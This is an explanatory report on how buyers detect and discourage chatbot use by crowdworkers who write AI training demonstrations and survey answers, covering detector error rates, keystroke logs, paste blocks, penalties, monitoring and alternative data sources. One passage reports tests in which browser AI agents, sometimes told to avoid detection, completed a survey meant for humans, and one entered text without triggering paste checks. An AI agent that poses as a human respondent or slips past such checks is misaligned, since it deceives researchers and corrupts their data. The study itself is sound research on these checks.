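Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had sent to a professional editing service. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. After human editors revised the manuscripts, one detector's rate rose from 25 to 32 percent, while another's fell from 17 to 8 percent. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it does not measure bias against non-native writers,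 but it shows that some detectors respond strongly to style.

Style may cause even more false positives with demonstrations. Vendors want answers that are complete, well organised and in the voice of an assistant, so a writer who follows the guidelines closely will sound somewhat like a chatbot. A detector that rarely flags human-written blog posts or novels could flag this writer's work more often.

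### What keystroke logs can show

A keystroke log provides evidence that does not depend on style. Typing a 300-character answer takes about 300 key presses, usually more because people correct mistakes. If the log contains only 40, most of the text probably came from somewhere else.

In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, a study of 928 Prolific participants, researchers checked every automatic flag by hand against the person's keystrokes. This protects honest writers who, for example, cut and paste their own sentences to reorder them.

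A log can show that someone did not type their answer, but usually not where the text came from. The preprint called the confirmed cases AI-assisted answers, while the published version describes them only as consistent with AI assistance or another form of outsourcing.

Participants with confirmed flags also scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the rest, which in a normal distribution would put their average above 93 percent of the other participants. But their answers to related questionnaire items were less consistent. Both differences would be expected if they gave the difficult questions to a chatbot and clicked carelessly through the rating scales.

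### Xu and Malkin's tests

Xu and Malkin compared several ways of detecting participants who used chatbots in their survey about drones. Pasting alone was weak evidence, since 30.7 percent of participants copied or pasted something at least once. Flagging only those who copied survey text and also pasted at least ten words from elsewhere excludes people who only looked up a term or corrected a phrase. Flagging those who pasted text for every open-ended question could still catch honest people who write their answers in another program.

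Xu and Malkin did not know which participants had used a chatbot. In a pilot, they had randomly assigned 88 students to use one or not, but the students behaved too differently from online workers for the results to help much. They therefore checked the other methods against the 46 of 199 participants who had broken a paste rule or admitted using a chatbot. These comparisons measure how well each method agrees with those flags rather than how often it is right.

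Self-reports added little to the paste rules, which had already flagged 17 of the 19 people who admitted using a chatbot, all of them on Mechanical Turk. Another 22 flagged participants on Mechanical Turk did not admit it, although they had been told that their answer would not affect payment. But self-reports can reveal chatbot use that other evidence misses. In the summarising experiment in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 31 of the 689 workers who had left no clear evidence of chatbot use said they had used one.

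Two researchers also judged the drone answers by reading them. They suspected 17.9 percent of participants of using a chatbot, and 80 percent of these were among the 46. Xu and Malkin think the two researchers did well mainly because few participants had tried to disguise a chatbot's writing, and they cite another study in which readers did only slightly better than chance. Experience with chatbots may help. Jabarian and Imas cite research in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing recognised its text accurately.

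Tab switching was a poor indicator of chatbot use. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that treated participants as suspect if they left the survey page at least as many times as there were open-ended questions. The rule agreed with the flags for 79.9 percent of participants, but suspecting nobody would have agreed for 76.9 percent. Their published scores imply that the rule picked out 24 of the 46 flagged participants and 18 of the other 153. Flagged and unflagged participants made almost the same number of mouse clicks.

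Open-ended check questions were more useful. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4 percent of the flagged participants answered "sphere" or "spherical", while 68.6 percent of the others answered "round" or "circle". The flagged participants also used more than one word 41.3 percent of the time, compared with 5.9 percent for the others. Most flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, so some of these differences may reflect the platform, and newer chatbots may answer differently. Traditional attention checks, such as an instruction to select a certain option, do little against chatbots, as Prolific also warns.

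Researchers are also testing whether the characters in pasted text can reveal AI use. Buschmann (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, registered a trial with about 450 people to test whether the type of quotation marks in an answer matches what its writer says about using AI. The trial ended in January 2026, but its registry entry has no results.

### How many flagged writers are innocent

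Even a fairly accurate detector can flag many honest people. Suppose 1,000 people each submit one answer, and 90 of them had a chatbot's help. A detector with an 80 percent detection rate and a 5 percent false positive rate would flag 72 of the 90, along with about 46 of the 910 people who worked alone. About 39 percent of the people flagged would therefore be innocent.

With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and π for the prevalence, the innocent share of those flagged is

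$$\frac{f(1-\pi)}{d\,\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table shows this share for a detection rate of 80 percent. The false positive rate in the last row is close to that of Binoculars on very short texts.

| False positive rate | 1% of answers assisted | 9% assisted | 33% assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 38% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 86% | 39% | 11% |
| 30% | 97% | 79% | 43% |

A detector's flag is much stronger evidence in a task where a third of answers involve a chatbot than in one where hardly any do. Jabarian and Imas propose that an organisation first decide what false positive rate it can accept, such as 0.5 percent, and set each detector's threshold to meet that limit. It can then choose the detector that misses the least chatbot text. In their test, only Pangram met a limit this strict without missing much more chatbot text.

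Combining two kinds of evidence also reduces false accusations. If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, requiring both to flag an answer leaves about 58 assisted answers and 2 honest ones. The share of flagged answers that are honest falls from 39 to 4 percent, but the checks miss 14 more assisted answers. A text detector and a keystroke log may be nearly independent, but two text detectors are less likely to be, because the same plain style could mislead both.

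A vendor checks the same writer's work many times, which also raises the risk of a false accusation. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, an honest writer who submits 100 demonstrations has a 63 percent chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Waiting for five flags before acting would reduce the risk to about 0.3 percent, but only if the errors were random. Errors caused by a person's style recur. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of all human answers might flag 20 percent of one writer's, and that writer would soon appear to be cheating regularly.

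Discarding a text requires less certainty than punishing its writer. In the example with 1,000 answers, removing everything the detector flagged would cut the assisted share from 9 to 2 percent and lose only 5 percent of the honest work. But the lost answers would not be a random sample. If the detector tends to flag formal or very simple writing, the remaining data will contain less of it.

### What researchers do with suspicious answers

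For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 and received 155 usable responses, mostly from people in language processing. Of the 100 respondents who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had seen model-written answers. The proportion was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed such answers. Researchers who worried about the problem may also have been more likely to respond.

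These 44 researchers relied mostly on impressions. The most common signs, each named by 63.6 percent, were a style that resembled AI writing and unusually fast completion. Fewer mentioned overly fluent or generic answers (43.2 percent), very similar answers from different workers (31.8 percent), or chatbot-style formatting marks (31.8 percent). Only five researchers had used an automated detector, and nine had learned of chatbot use because workers disclosed it.

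Speed is a doubtful sign of chatbot use, since the suspected chatbot users in the drone survey took no less time than the others. Formatting marks are good evidence in a survey answer, where people rarely type them, but much weaker evidence in a demonstration, because the guidelines may require headings and lists.

Most of the researchers (56.8 percent) excluded the suspicious answers. Some kept them with a label (27.3 percent), analysed them separately (25.0 percent) or used them like any other answer (13.6 percent). Some did more than one of these.

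Of the researchers, 38.6 percent rejected submissions and the same share blocked workers from further work. Seven researchers withheld payment, while 29.5 percent took no action. Velutharambath and colleagues point out the ethical problem of penalising workers on such unreliable evidence. Xu and Malkin avoided this problem by paying everyone, including workers they suspected of using chatbots.

### Wrongful accusation and privacy

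Rejected submissions lower a crowdworker's approval rating, which can limit access to later tasks, and a contractor can lose the job. People whose natural style is unusually formal or repetitive may face a greater risk. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, describe an autistic student and an autistic professor who were falsely accused of using AI. To test for a wider pattern, they ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector, which flagged 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent from general forums.

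The gap remained, at 1.7 and 1.2 percent, when the researchers cut all the posts to 300 words. But the detector dates from 2019 and was made for GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current products. The researchers also could not confirm which writers were autistic, or that people had written every post without AI.

Janga and Zhan conclude that nobody should be punished on a detector's score alone, and so do Karr and colleagues, who suggest also considering drafts, revision histories and the writer's own explanation of the work. A writer can offer these only after learning of the accusation, and some reviewers on OpenAI projects may not tell writers why they are suspicious.

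Keystroke logs can be used to clear honest writers as well as to catch dishonest ones. A log that shows someone typing an answer over 20 minutes, with pauses and corrections, is good evidence against a detector's flag. A company loses much of the value of these logs if it keeps them only to catch cheats and doesn't let writers use them in their defence.

But logs also collect private information. A full record includes sentences the writer deleted, and a log of pasted text may contain a password or part of a personal message pasted by accident. Xu and Malkin recorded typing, pasted text and internet addresses, and told participants so in the consent form. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends recording only patterns of input, such as whether a person typed or pasted, and never sensitive content.

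Recording less makes some checks impossible. The number of key presses and the length of each paste can show that a person did not type a long answer, but not whether the pasted words came from the task, the writer's own draft or a chatbot. In one case, Xu and Malkin could identify the source only because the pasted text included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's interface. A vendor could keep the full log for a short time, use it only when a writer disputes a flag, and then delete it.

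Commercial text detectors also raise a privacy problem, because using one usually means sending the text to another company. Karr and colleagues warn universities to check data protection rules before uploading students' confidential work. A demonstration may also contain confidential material, such as a lawyer's account of a real case or a client's unpublished request.

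## Discouraging chatbot use with rules, obstacles and incentives

A buyer who can't reliably detect chatbot text can try to stop people from submitting it. Writers gain from cheating when the time saved is worth more to them than the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss. Obstacles such as blocked pasting reduce the time saved, monitoring raises the chance of detection, and the threat of dismissal raises the loss. A rule against chatbots changes none of these unless writers expect the buyer to enforce it, though some people will follow a rule just because they're asked to. Researchers have tested several of these measures in summary-writing tasks and surveys. Data vendors use many of them but have published no comparable trials.

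### Requests and obstacles in the summarising task

The largest test is the second experiment in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. In July 2023, the researchers asked 720 Prolific workers to summarise a medical abstract and randomly divided them into nine groups. Three groups read only that the researchers expected good summaries and would inspect some of them. Three read an indirect request for their best human-written summary, in their own words. The other three read a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, and a warning that the researchers would monitor for it.

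In each set of three groups, one faced no obstacle, one saw the abstract as an image and so could not copy its text, and one could not copy or paste at all. The table shows the classifier's estimate of chatbot use in each group, in percent.

| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 21.5 | 24.1 |
| Indirect | 28.5 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
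| Direct | 24.0 | 15.9 | 15.8 |

Combining a direct request with either the image or the paste block reduced estimated use by a little over two-fifths. Averaged across the table, the direct request lowered use by about 6 percentage points, the image by 8 and the paste block by 7. The indirect request lowered it by 2 points, which could be due to chance.

The direct request included a warning, so the experiment cannot show whether workers complied out of respect for the researchers' wishes or fear of being caught. Workers who knew that researchers had studied chatbot use on such platforms were no less likely to use a chatbot.

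The other two measures of chatbot use also fell, but in a different pattern. When the researchers directly asked workers not to use a chatbot but added no obstacle, the share who admitted using one dropped from 15.8 to 3.0 percent, while the classifier's estimate fell by less than 4 percentage points. Some workers probably still used a chatbot but were less willing to say so, even though the researchers promised to pay them either way.

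When the researchers combined the direct request with the paste block, they found no clear evidence of chatbot use, yet 9.1 percent of the group admitted using one. A worker who retyped a chatbot's answer would probably not finish impossibly fast or paste in traces of ChatGPT's web page. Each group had only about 80 people, so some of the differences between groups may be due to chance.

The classifier may understate how well the measures worked. If its false positives added 5 percentage points to the estimate in every group, actual use would have fallen from 22.6 to 10.9 percent, a drop of more than half.

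### Side effects

Workers who read the direct request left more of the essential information out of their summaries. The published paper gives the loss of keywords as 5.8 percent, and the preprint gives 6.2 percent for summaries that the classifier labelled human. These are probably percentage points, like the paper's other estimates of this kind. If so, the drop would be large, since the average for human summaries was about 31 percent.

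The researchers suggest that workers avoided reusing phrases from the abstract because they worried about appearing to have used AI. The study's measure of quality counts exact keywords, so a good paraphrase scores lower. The summaries may therefore have become less useful, or they may only have become less similar to the original.

None of the measures made the summaries significantly more varied. This is unsurprising, since removing a tenth of the answers usually changes their average similarity very little.

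Blocking pasting also makes the people who still use a chatbot harder to find, because the buyer can no longer check who pasted a whole answer.

### A promise and a paste block in the drone survey

Xu and Malkin tested a request and a paste block separately in their survey about drones. On Prolific, they showed 50 people a page explaining that they wanted the real opinions of real people, and asked them to agree to complete the survey without AI. They flagged nobody in this group, compared with 4 of 50 in the group without the request.

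The difference was not statistically significant. If the request had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 percent of the time, before correcting for the number of tests. A group of 50 would produce no flags more than a third of the time even if the true flag rate were 2 percent. The flagging rules also relied on people pasting text or admitting to AI use, and someone who had just promised not to use AI had more reason to avoid both.

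They tested the paste block on Mechanical Turk, where they had flagged 83.7 percent of participants when pasting was allowed. Of the 51 people tested with the block, at least 27.5 percent seemed to have used a chatbot anyway. The researchers judged this from the answers and other records because the paste rules no longer applied, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Seven people had no keystroke data and may have disabled the script that blocked pasting.

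In addition, 29.4 percent of the group gave poor answers. Some wrote only "yes" or "no" to open-ended questions, and one wrote "traffic jam" in response to a question about combining personal data. Xu and Malkin advise researchers to keep allowing copy and paste, although they think blocking it might work better on other platforms.

### How an obstacle can produce careless answers

A paste block makes one way of saving effort more expensive, but writers have others. Suppose a writer chooses the way of answering with the lowest total cost

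$$v\,t + p\,L$$

where *t* is the time it takes, *v* the value of a minute, *p* the chance of losing the account and *L* the loss. The table uses the crowdworker from the earlier example, whose time is worth $0.25 a minute and whose account is worth $50. The chances of losing the account are invented.

| Way of answering | Minutes | Chance of losing the account | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 4 | 0% | $1.00 |
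| Chatbot answer, pasted | 1 | 0.5% | $0.50 |
| Chatbot answer, retyped | 4 | 0.5% | $1.25 |
| Careless one-liner | 1 | 1% | $0.75 |

Using a chatbot is the writer's best option when pasting is possible. Blocking pasting forces the writer to retype the chatbot's answer, which makes honest work the better option of the two. But a one-line answer then becomes the best option overall, and it stays better for the writer than honest work until the chance of losing the account for it exceeds 1.5 percent. A buyer who blocks pasting therefore also has to reject careless answers.

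The summarising experiment showed no such switch. Neither obstacle significantly reduced the keywords in the summaries, perhaps because Prolific's workers were more conscientious, or because the task required at least 100 words. The obstacles did seem to remove chatbots' time advantage, since among workers who faced one, suspected chatbot users were not significantly faster than the rest.

Switching from chatbot answers to careless ones is bad for the buyer if nobody reviews the work, because useless demonstrations replace fluent and often correct ones. If someone does review it, careless answers are easier to remove than chatbot answers, since a reviewer can spot one like "traffic jam" at a glance.

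### Chatbots that read images and fill in forms

The image obstacle from July 2023 became much weaker that September, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT to accept images and a worker could give it a screenshot instead of copied text. Rilla and colleagues point out that screen-sharing tools also bypass such barriers. They suggest barriers that are harder to bypass, such as spoken answers, webcam recordings or supervised video calls, but these make the work slower and more intrusive for honest workers too.

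Some AI agents can now operate a web browser and fill in forms. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three of them, from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, on three versions of the drone survey: one with no restrictions, one with the request to avoid AI, and one with pasting blocked. They ran each agent 30 times on each version, and their instructions ranged from a plain command to fill out the survey to a command to avoid detection. The table shows in how many of the 30 runs the agent completed the survey.

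| Agent | No restrictions | Request not to use AI | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 17 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 21 | 7 | 0 |

The request worked well because the agents often refused after reading it. The paste block stopped only Perplexity's agent, which pasted its text. Claude's agent entered text without triggering paste events. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them refuse more often, apparently because it drew their attention to the need for authentic answers.

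These results may not carry over to demonstrations. Gemini's agent refused because the survey's consent form made clear that the survey was for people, but a task such as writing a helpful answer about candle wax may look like an ordinary request. The tests also used the agents available in February 2026. A determined worker could write better instructions for an agent or use a chatbot in a separate window.

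### Threats and penalties

A trial by CloudResearch suggests that warning people of a penalty reduces chatbot use more than only telling them not to use one. *Are Large Language Models a Large Research Problem?* describes a survey on the company's platform, Connect. One group received no instruction about AI, a second was told not to use it, and a third was warned that the company would reject AI-written work. The instruction reduced detected use somewhat, and the warning reduced it most, to 1 person in 100. But the company gives no figures for the other two groups, relied on detectors that it admits are imperfect, and has an interest in showing that its participants follow instructions.

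A warning without a penalty may do little to discourage chatbot use. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, gave 21 people a chatbot to help them write opinion pieces and told about half of them that a detector would scan the result. On a scale where 1 means the whole text matches a chatbot's message, the warned writers scored 0.953 and the others 0.978. This is weak evidence about rule-breaking because the participants were few, were mainly the researcher's own contacts, and had permission to use the chatbot.

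Tabach also cites two studies of student plagiarism. In one, plagiarism fell from 21 to 2 percent over successive classes after a medical school introduced detection software and penalties. In the other, a warning about detection software reduced it only from 20.5 to 16.2 percent. The studies involved different students, but the contrast fits the idea that people respond more to consequences than to being watched.

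For penalties to deter anyone, a buyer has to review some of the work, recognise chatbot text and then act. The chance of punishment for one chatbot answer is

$$p = r\,d\,s$$

where *r* is the share of submissions reviewed, *d* the share of chatbot answers that reviewers recognise, and *s* the share of recognised cases in which the buyer punishes the writer. If reviewers check 5 percent of submissions and recognise 30 percent of the chatbot answers, and the buyer always acts, *p* is 1.5 percent, just enough to make cheating unprofitable for the crowdworker in the example. If the buyer acts in only one case out of ten, reviewers have to check half of all submissions to achieve the same effect.

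Sehgal and colleagues found that requesters on Prolific paid for assisted work even when they had banned AI, so *p* is close to zero there. Buyers of training data seem stricter, at least on OpenAI projects, where contractors have lost their jobs for using AI.

Even a small chance of punishment affects heavy users most. If each chatbot answer has a 1.5 percent chance of being caught, someone who submits 100 of them has a 78 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰). This helps buyers because heavy users supply much of the chatbot text. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, leaving out the 21 heaviest users reduced the rate of assisted submissions by 59 percent, more than any combination of request and obstacle did in the summarising experiment. The researchers could identify these workers only in hindsight, from their chat histories. They recommend that platforms combine signs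 of poor quality across many studies to find such workers earlier.

Under stricter penalties, honest workers who are flagged by mistake can lose pay or their accounts. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing incentives for studies in which people make decisions with AI, also warns that penalties may discourage people from taking part. If careful writers leave first because they have other options, the remaining workforce could be worse than before.

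### Paying for quality

Raising the flat rate is unlikely to help by itself, because it also makes each saved minute worth more. A bonus for good work is a more direct incentive, but writers may also earn it by submitting a chatbot's work.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses this problem for people who complete tasks with AI help. Suppose a chatbot's answer is wrong with probability ε, and checking it costs the writer *c* in effort. If checking always finds the mistake, it raises the chance of earning a bonus *b* for a correct answer by ε. The writer will check only if

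$$\varepsilon\, b \ge c \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \ge \frac{c}{\varepsilon}$$

The bonus needed to keep someone from relying on a chatbot rises as the chatbot becomes more accurate. If checking costs $2, the bonus has to be at least $10 when the chatbot is wrong 20 percent of the time, and at least $200 when it is wrong 1 percent of the time.

The paper proposes audits whose effect depends on how often the buyer runs them, not on how often the AI is wrong. If one task in five contains a planted mistake, a $10 bonus for finding it is enough incentive, however accurate the chatbot is on other tasks. For demonstrations, a buyer could mix in requests that current chatbots are known to answer wrongly, though it would have to replace them as chatbots improve. The result is theoretical and assumes that writers weigh the odds.

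*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) deals with a similar problem among annotators who judge answers rather than write them. It says that buyers rely on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts, and proposes mixing in questions chosen to reveal how carefully an annotator works.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calculates how far two simple bonus schemes fall short of an ideal in which the buyer can see quality perfectly, given *n* checked samples. The shortfall is proportional to 1/*n* for a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality, and to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for a single bonus above a threshold. Going from 100 to 400 checked samples therefore cuts the first shortfall to a quarter of its size, but the second only to about 44 percent. Demonstrations would probably need more checking than choices between two answers, because their quality is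 harder to measure.

Experiments suggest that the effect of a bonus depends on what it rewards. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two trials on Prolific. In the larger one, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera, half of them with a built-in chatbot that they had to use at least once. Some could earn an originality bonus, which went only to the most distinctive pitches, and others could earn a quality bonus, which went to everyone who met a standard.

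Among people with the chatbot, a median of 67 percent of the final text matched its output when the bonus rewarded originality, compared with 87 percent when it rewarded quality. The originality group's pitches were also more varied on six of seven measures of meaning and style, but scored somewhat lower on technical quality. In the smaller trial, where 200 people wrote short stories, the difference in variety was not statistically significant.

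Unlike the other bonus, the originality bonus was also a competition, so either the reward for originality or the competition could explain the result. People were free to use the chatbot, and those rewarded for originality still used it but kept less of its text. A buyer might use such a bonus for stories or jokes, but it would be a poor choice for the tablecloth question, because a writer who wants to stand out might suggest something other than freezing and ironing.

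*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that, in judgment tasks, a bonus for accuracy did not significantly improve the ratings people made with AI help or make them rely on the AI less.

### Watching the screen

Screen monitoring raises the chance of detecting chatbot use without requiring a reviewer to judge the text. Some training jobs routinely include it. A contractor on the Mercor project where hundreds of people wrote requests and ideal answers had to agree to install monitoring software before starting, according to the Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026).

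No published trial shows how much monitoring reduces chatbot use in data work. A writer can evade it by reading a chatbot's answer on a phone and typing it in, and one Mercor contractor turned the monitoring software off. Xu and Malkin consider screen recording a last resort for researchers because it invades privacy and people can still get around it. They also suggest locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams.

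Jo and Raghavan used a milder version of this. Participants had to keep the page in full screen and could not switch tabs or paste from elsewhere. The researchers still removed sessions in which people typed with suspiciously few pauses and corrections, as someone would when copying from another device.

Monitoring affects all workers, including those who never use a chatbot. A report by Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, and GIZ, Germany's development agency, draws on more than 35 expert interviews about data work and content moderation in Africa and Asia. It describes companies that track workers through webcams, mouse movements, keystrokes and browser use. Workers can lose bonuses for missing targets, and some lose their accounts without a clear reason or a chance to appeal. The report does not examine chatbot use, but a vendor that adds monitoring to catch it can create the same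 problems. Monitoring may also partly defeat its own purpose, because people are less afraid to lose a job they dislike.

Monitoring may also face legal limits. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 under the EU's data protection law about tracking and biometric checks at Outlier. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

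### Prolific's advice to researchers

Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* recommends asking about specific, recent experiences or about material that participants have just seen. It also advises researchers to say near the start that AI is not allowed, explain why, and repeat this before important written questions. Researchers can also show text as an image or block pasting where the software allows it.

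The guide overstates some of the evidence for this. It says that combining the two obstacles nearly halved chatbot use, but the summarising experiment never combined them. Chatbot use nearly halved when a direct request was combined with one obstacle. The guide also cites a fall from 10.9 to 7.1 percent as the effect of explicit instructions, but these figures cover only clear evidence of chatbot use. The classifier's estimates for the same groups were 27.6 and 24.0 percent.

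Prolific also lists techniques that it says do not help:

- Traditional attention checks, because AI passes about 99.8 percent of them.
- Instructions hidden in white text, which are unreliable and can confuse people who use dark mode or assistive technology.
- CAPTCHAs, because a person can solve one and then use a chatbot.
- Researchers' own checks of typing speed or tab switching, which can flag fast typists and people working from notes.

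Xu and Malkin partly disagree. They think hidden instructions are easy enough to add that they are worth considering, though they did not test them, and they recommend recording when people copy and paste. The source that Prolific cites against hidden text dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. Prolific offers its own behavioural checks, so it has an interest in steering researchers away from making their own.

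Prolific says its check for chatbot help had a precision of 98.7 percent in testing, meaning that 98.7 percent of the answers it flagged were written with a chatbot's help. Precision depends on how common chatbot use is among the answers being checked. If half of the test answers involved a chatbot and the check caught 80 percent of those, then about 87 percent of its flags would be correct in a study where 8 percent of answers involved a chatbot. In a study where 1 percent of answers did, about 43 percent of its flags would be correct.

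The guide says none of its techniques is in itself a reason to reject someone's work. This protects honest participants from mistaken rejections but weakens the deterrent. Xu and Malkin think Prolific's complex rules on rejection probably lead researchers to report too few cases.

Prolific also advises against using the check when people have to look things up, which makes it a poor fit for many demonstrations. A careful writer who looks up the ironing temperature for polyester leaves the page and may paste in a number, and the check could wrongly flag this as chatbot use.

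## Collection designs that depend less on unaided crowd writing

Rules, obstacles and monitoring are meant to make crowdworkers write without help. A developer can instead choose different writers, collect work people already did, have people revise a model's drafts, or ask them only to judge answers. The evidence on these designs comes from open research datasets and journalists' reports on data vendors.

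### A thousand selected answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing research dataset, editing some of them. (The paper sometimes counts the last 250 together as hand-written.)

Their largest source was Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They picked the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10 and was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long. They also dropped answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. The people who wrote these answers weren't paid by the task, and the minimum length excluded hurried one-line answers.

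In their own answers, the researchers aimed for a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it. This formula resembles a crowdworker's stock opening, but the researchers chose it deliberately, and their preliminary experiments suggested that it improved the model.

Crowdworkers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of the leading chatbots of early 2023. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43 percent of the time against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard, and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

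To test the effects of quality and quantity separately, the LIMA researchers fine-tuned smaller models on Stack Exchange answers alone. A model trained on 2,000 filtered answers scored half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Using up to 16 times as many filtered answers brought no further improvement. But GPT-3.5 gave the scores, and the filter had removed every short answer, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-3.5's bias toward longer answers. Zhao and colleagues later trained a model on Alpaca's longest answers, and it beat LIMA in most comparisons that did not end in a tie. This suggests that careful selection is not always worth the effort.

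In such a small dataset, a few examples can have a large effect, so a few careless ones could plausibly do real damage. When Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations with several turns, the share of excellent replies in ten test chats rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

The LIMA paper names the mental effort of writing such examples as the method's main limit, since it is hard to scale up. A small group of writers also tends to think alike. One group of researchers wrote the training requests and another wrote the test requests, but the two had talked beforehand, and the paper acknowledges some overlap in their ideas. This may have made the test easier for the LIMA model. A developer who repeats the method today also has to check whether newer forum answers came from chatbots.

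### Employees and professional annotators

The software company Databricks had a legal reason to want human answers. It had trained its first Dolly model on Alpaca, whose answers came from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' answers to build a competitor. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), Databricks therefore held a contest among its 5,000 employees to produce new data. Employees wrote questions and answers, summaries and creative prose (Tech Brew, *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data*, 2023), producing about 15,000 demonstrations.

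Databricks told the employees not to use generative AI for requests or answers, and not to take information from the web, except from Wikipedia for certain kinds of task. For some of these tasks, Databricks asked them to copy a Wikipedia passage into the request for the answer to draw on.

Some entries had the same text in two fields, whether through haste or by mistake. Databricks later removed entries whose answer was identical to the request. Where the answer was identical to the reference passage, it deleted the passage and relabelled the entry as a question without a source text. The copied text therefore stayed in the dataset as an answer, and a developer can no longer find it by comparing the answer with the passage.

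Salaried employees do not gain from finishing more tasks per hour, but they have other work to do. Databricks kept its guidelines short to encourage people to complete the tasks, and warned that this might have made the answers less consistent. In *How to find issues in dolly-15k to improve LLM training*, cmauck10 reports inaccurate, unhelpful and poorly written answers, as well as vague requests, but does not say how common these problems are and was promoting data-cleaning methods to fix them.

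Professional annotators wrote the 10,000 demonstrations in *No Robots*, another dataset from 2023. Hugging Face, the company that released it and that hosts models and datasets, says that no GPT model generated the data and calls the annotators skilled. But in the dataset's description, the sections on who the annotators were and how they worked contain only the placeholder "More Information Needed", so a developer who uses the data has to trust that somebody checked for chatbot use.

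Hugging Face also warns that benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge may favour models trained on GPT answers, and recommends human evaluation as well. A developer who relies on such a benchmark could wrongly conclude that human demonstrations were a waste of money.

### Specialists hired by vendors

Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the vendor Handshake used specialists on Project Stagecraft, which it ran for OpenAI. A contractor said that the project had employed 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers and paid at least $50 an hour. A project spreadsheet listed occupations including pilots, pharmacists and soil scientists.

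The freelancers mainly wrote requests. They invented a person in their occupation and gave that person a goal, reference material and a finished product to ask for, such as a ten-page review of medical literature. In one example, a theatre manager wants a payroll spreadsheet based on a musicians' union agreement. The training guide told the freelancers to phrase the request as they would for a colleague, without adding detail they thought an AI might need.

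This design asks specialists what people in a job need and how they ask for it, which a model may not know. But a chatbot can also invent a task for a theatre manager. Handshake reviewed each submission twice, once with an expert from the industry, and OpenAI reviewed it a third time. An expert can notice that a form does not exist or that nobody would want a particular spreadsheet, but may have no reason to question a realistic task that a chatbot wrote.

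Some experts use chatbots too. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* reports that 9 of the 155 researchers who answered a survey about chatbot-written responses said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of it, though they had not been told to avoid it.

Handshake could also punish rule-breaking severely. Business Insider reports that some contractors on its OpenAI projects lost pay for completed work, up to several thousand dollars each, after the company accused them of breaking platform rules. At least one received an email saying they could not appeal. If the specialist in the earlier example stood to lose $3,000 in unpaid wages as well as $10,000 of future work, cheating would be profitable only if the chance of detection were below 1.4 percent, instead of 1.8 percent. But an honest specialist who was wrongly accused would lose just as much.

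### Files from past jobs

A developer can avoid commissioning much new writing by buying work that already exists. TechCrunch's *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs* (2026) summarises a January 2026 Wired report that OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors to upload files from past and current jobs. OpenAI wanted the file itself, not a summary, and accepted formats such as documents, spreadsheets, presentations and code.

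According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, contractors had to pair each file with the request that led to it, such as a manager's instruction. OpenAI preferred work that had taken hours or days. A request paired with the finished work has the form of a demonstration, but according to an internal document, the purpose was to measure how well models perform, so OpenAI may have used the files as tests rather than as training demonstrations.

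Since the contractor has already done the work, using a chatbot would save little writing time. The contractor also did the work for someone who needed it, and may have revised it after complaints. But a contractor with no suitable file could ask a chatbot to invent both the manager's email and the spreadsheet. Even a real file may contain chatbot text if it was made after 2022. A file's editing history could help show where it came from, but removing confidential details may erase that history.

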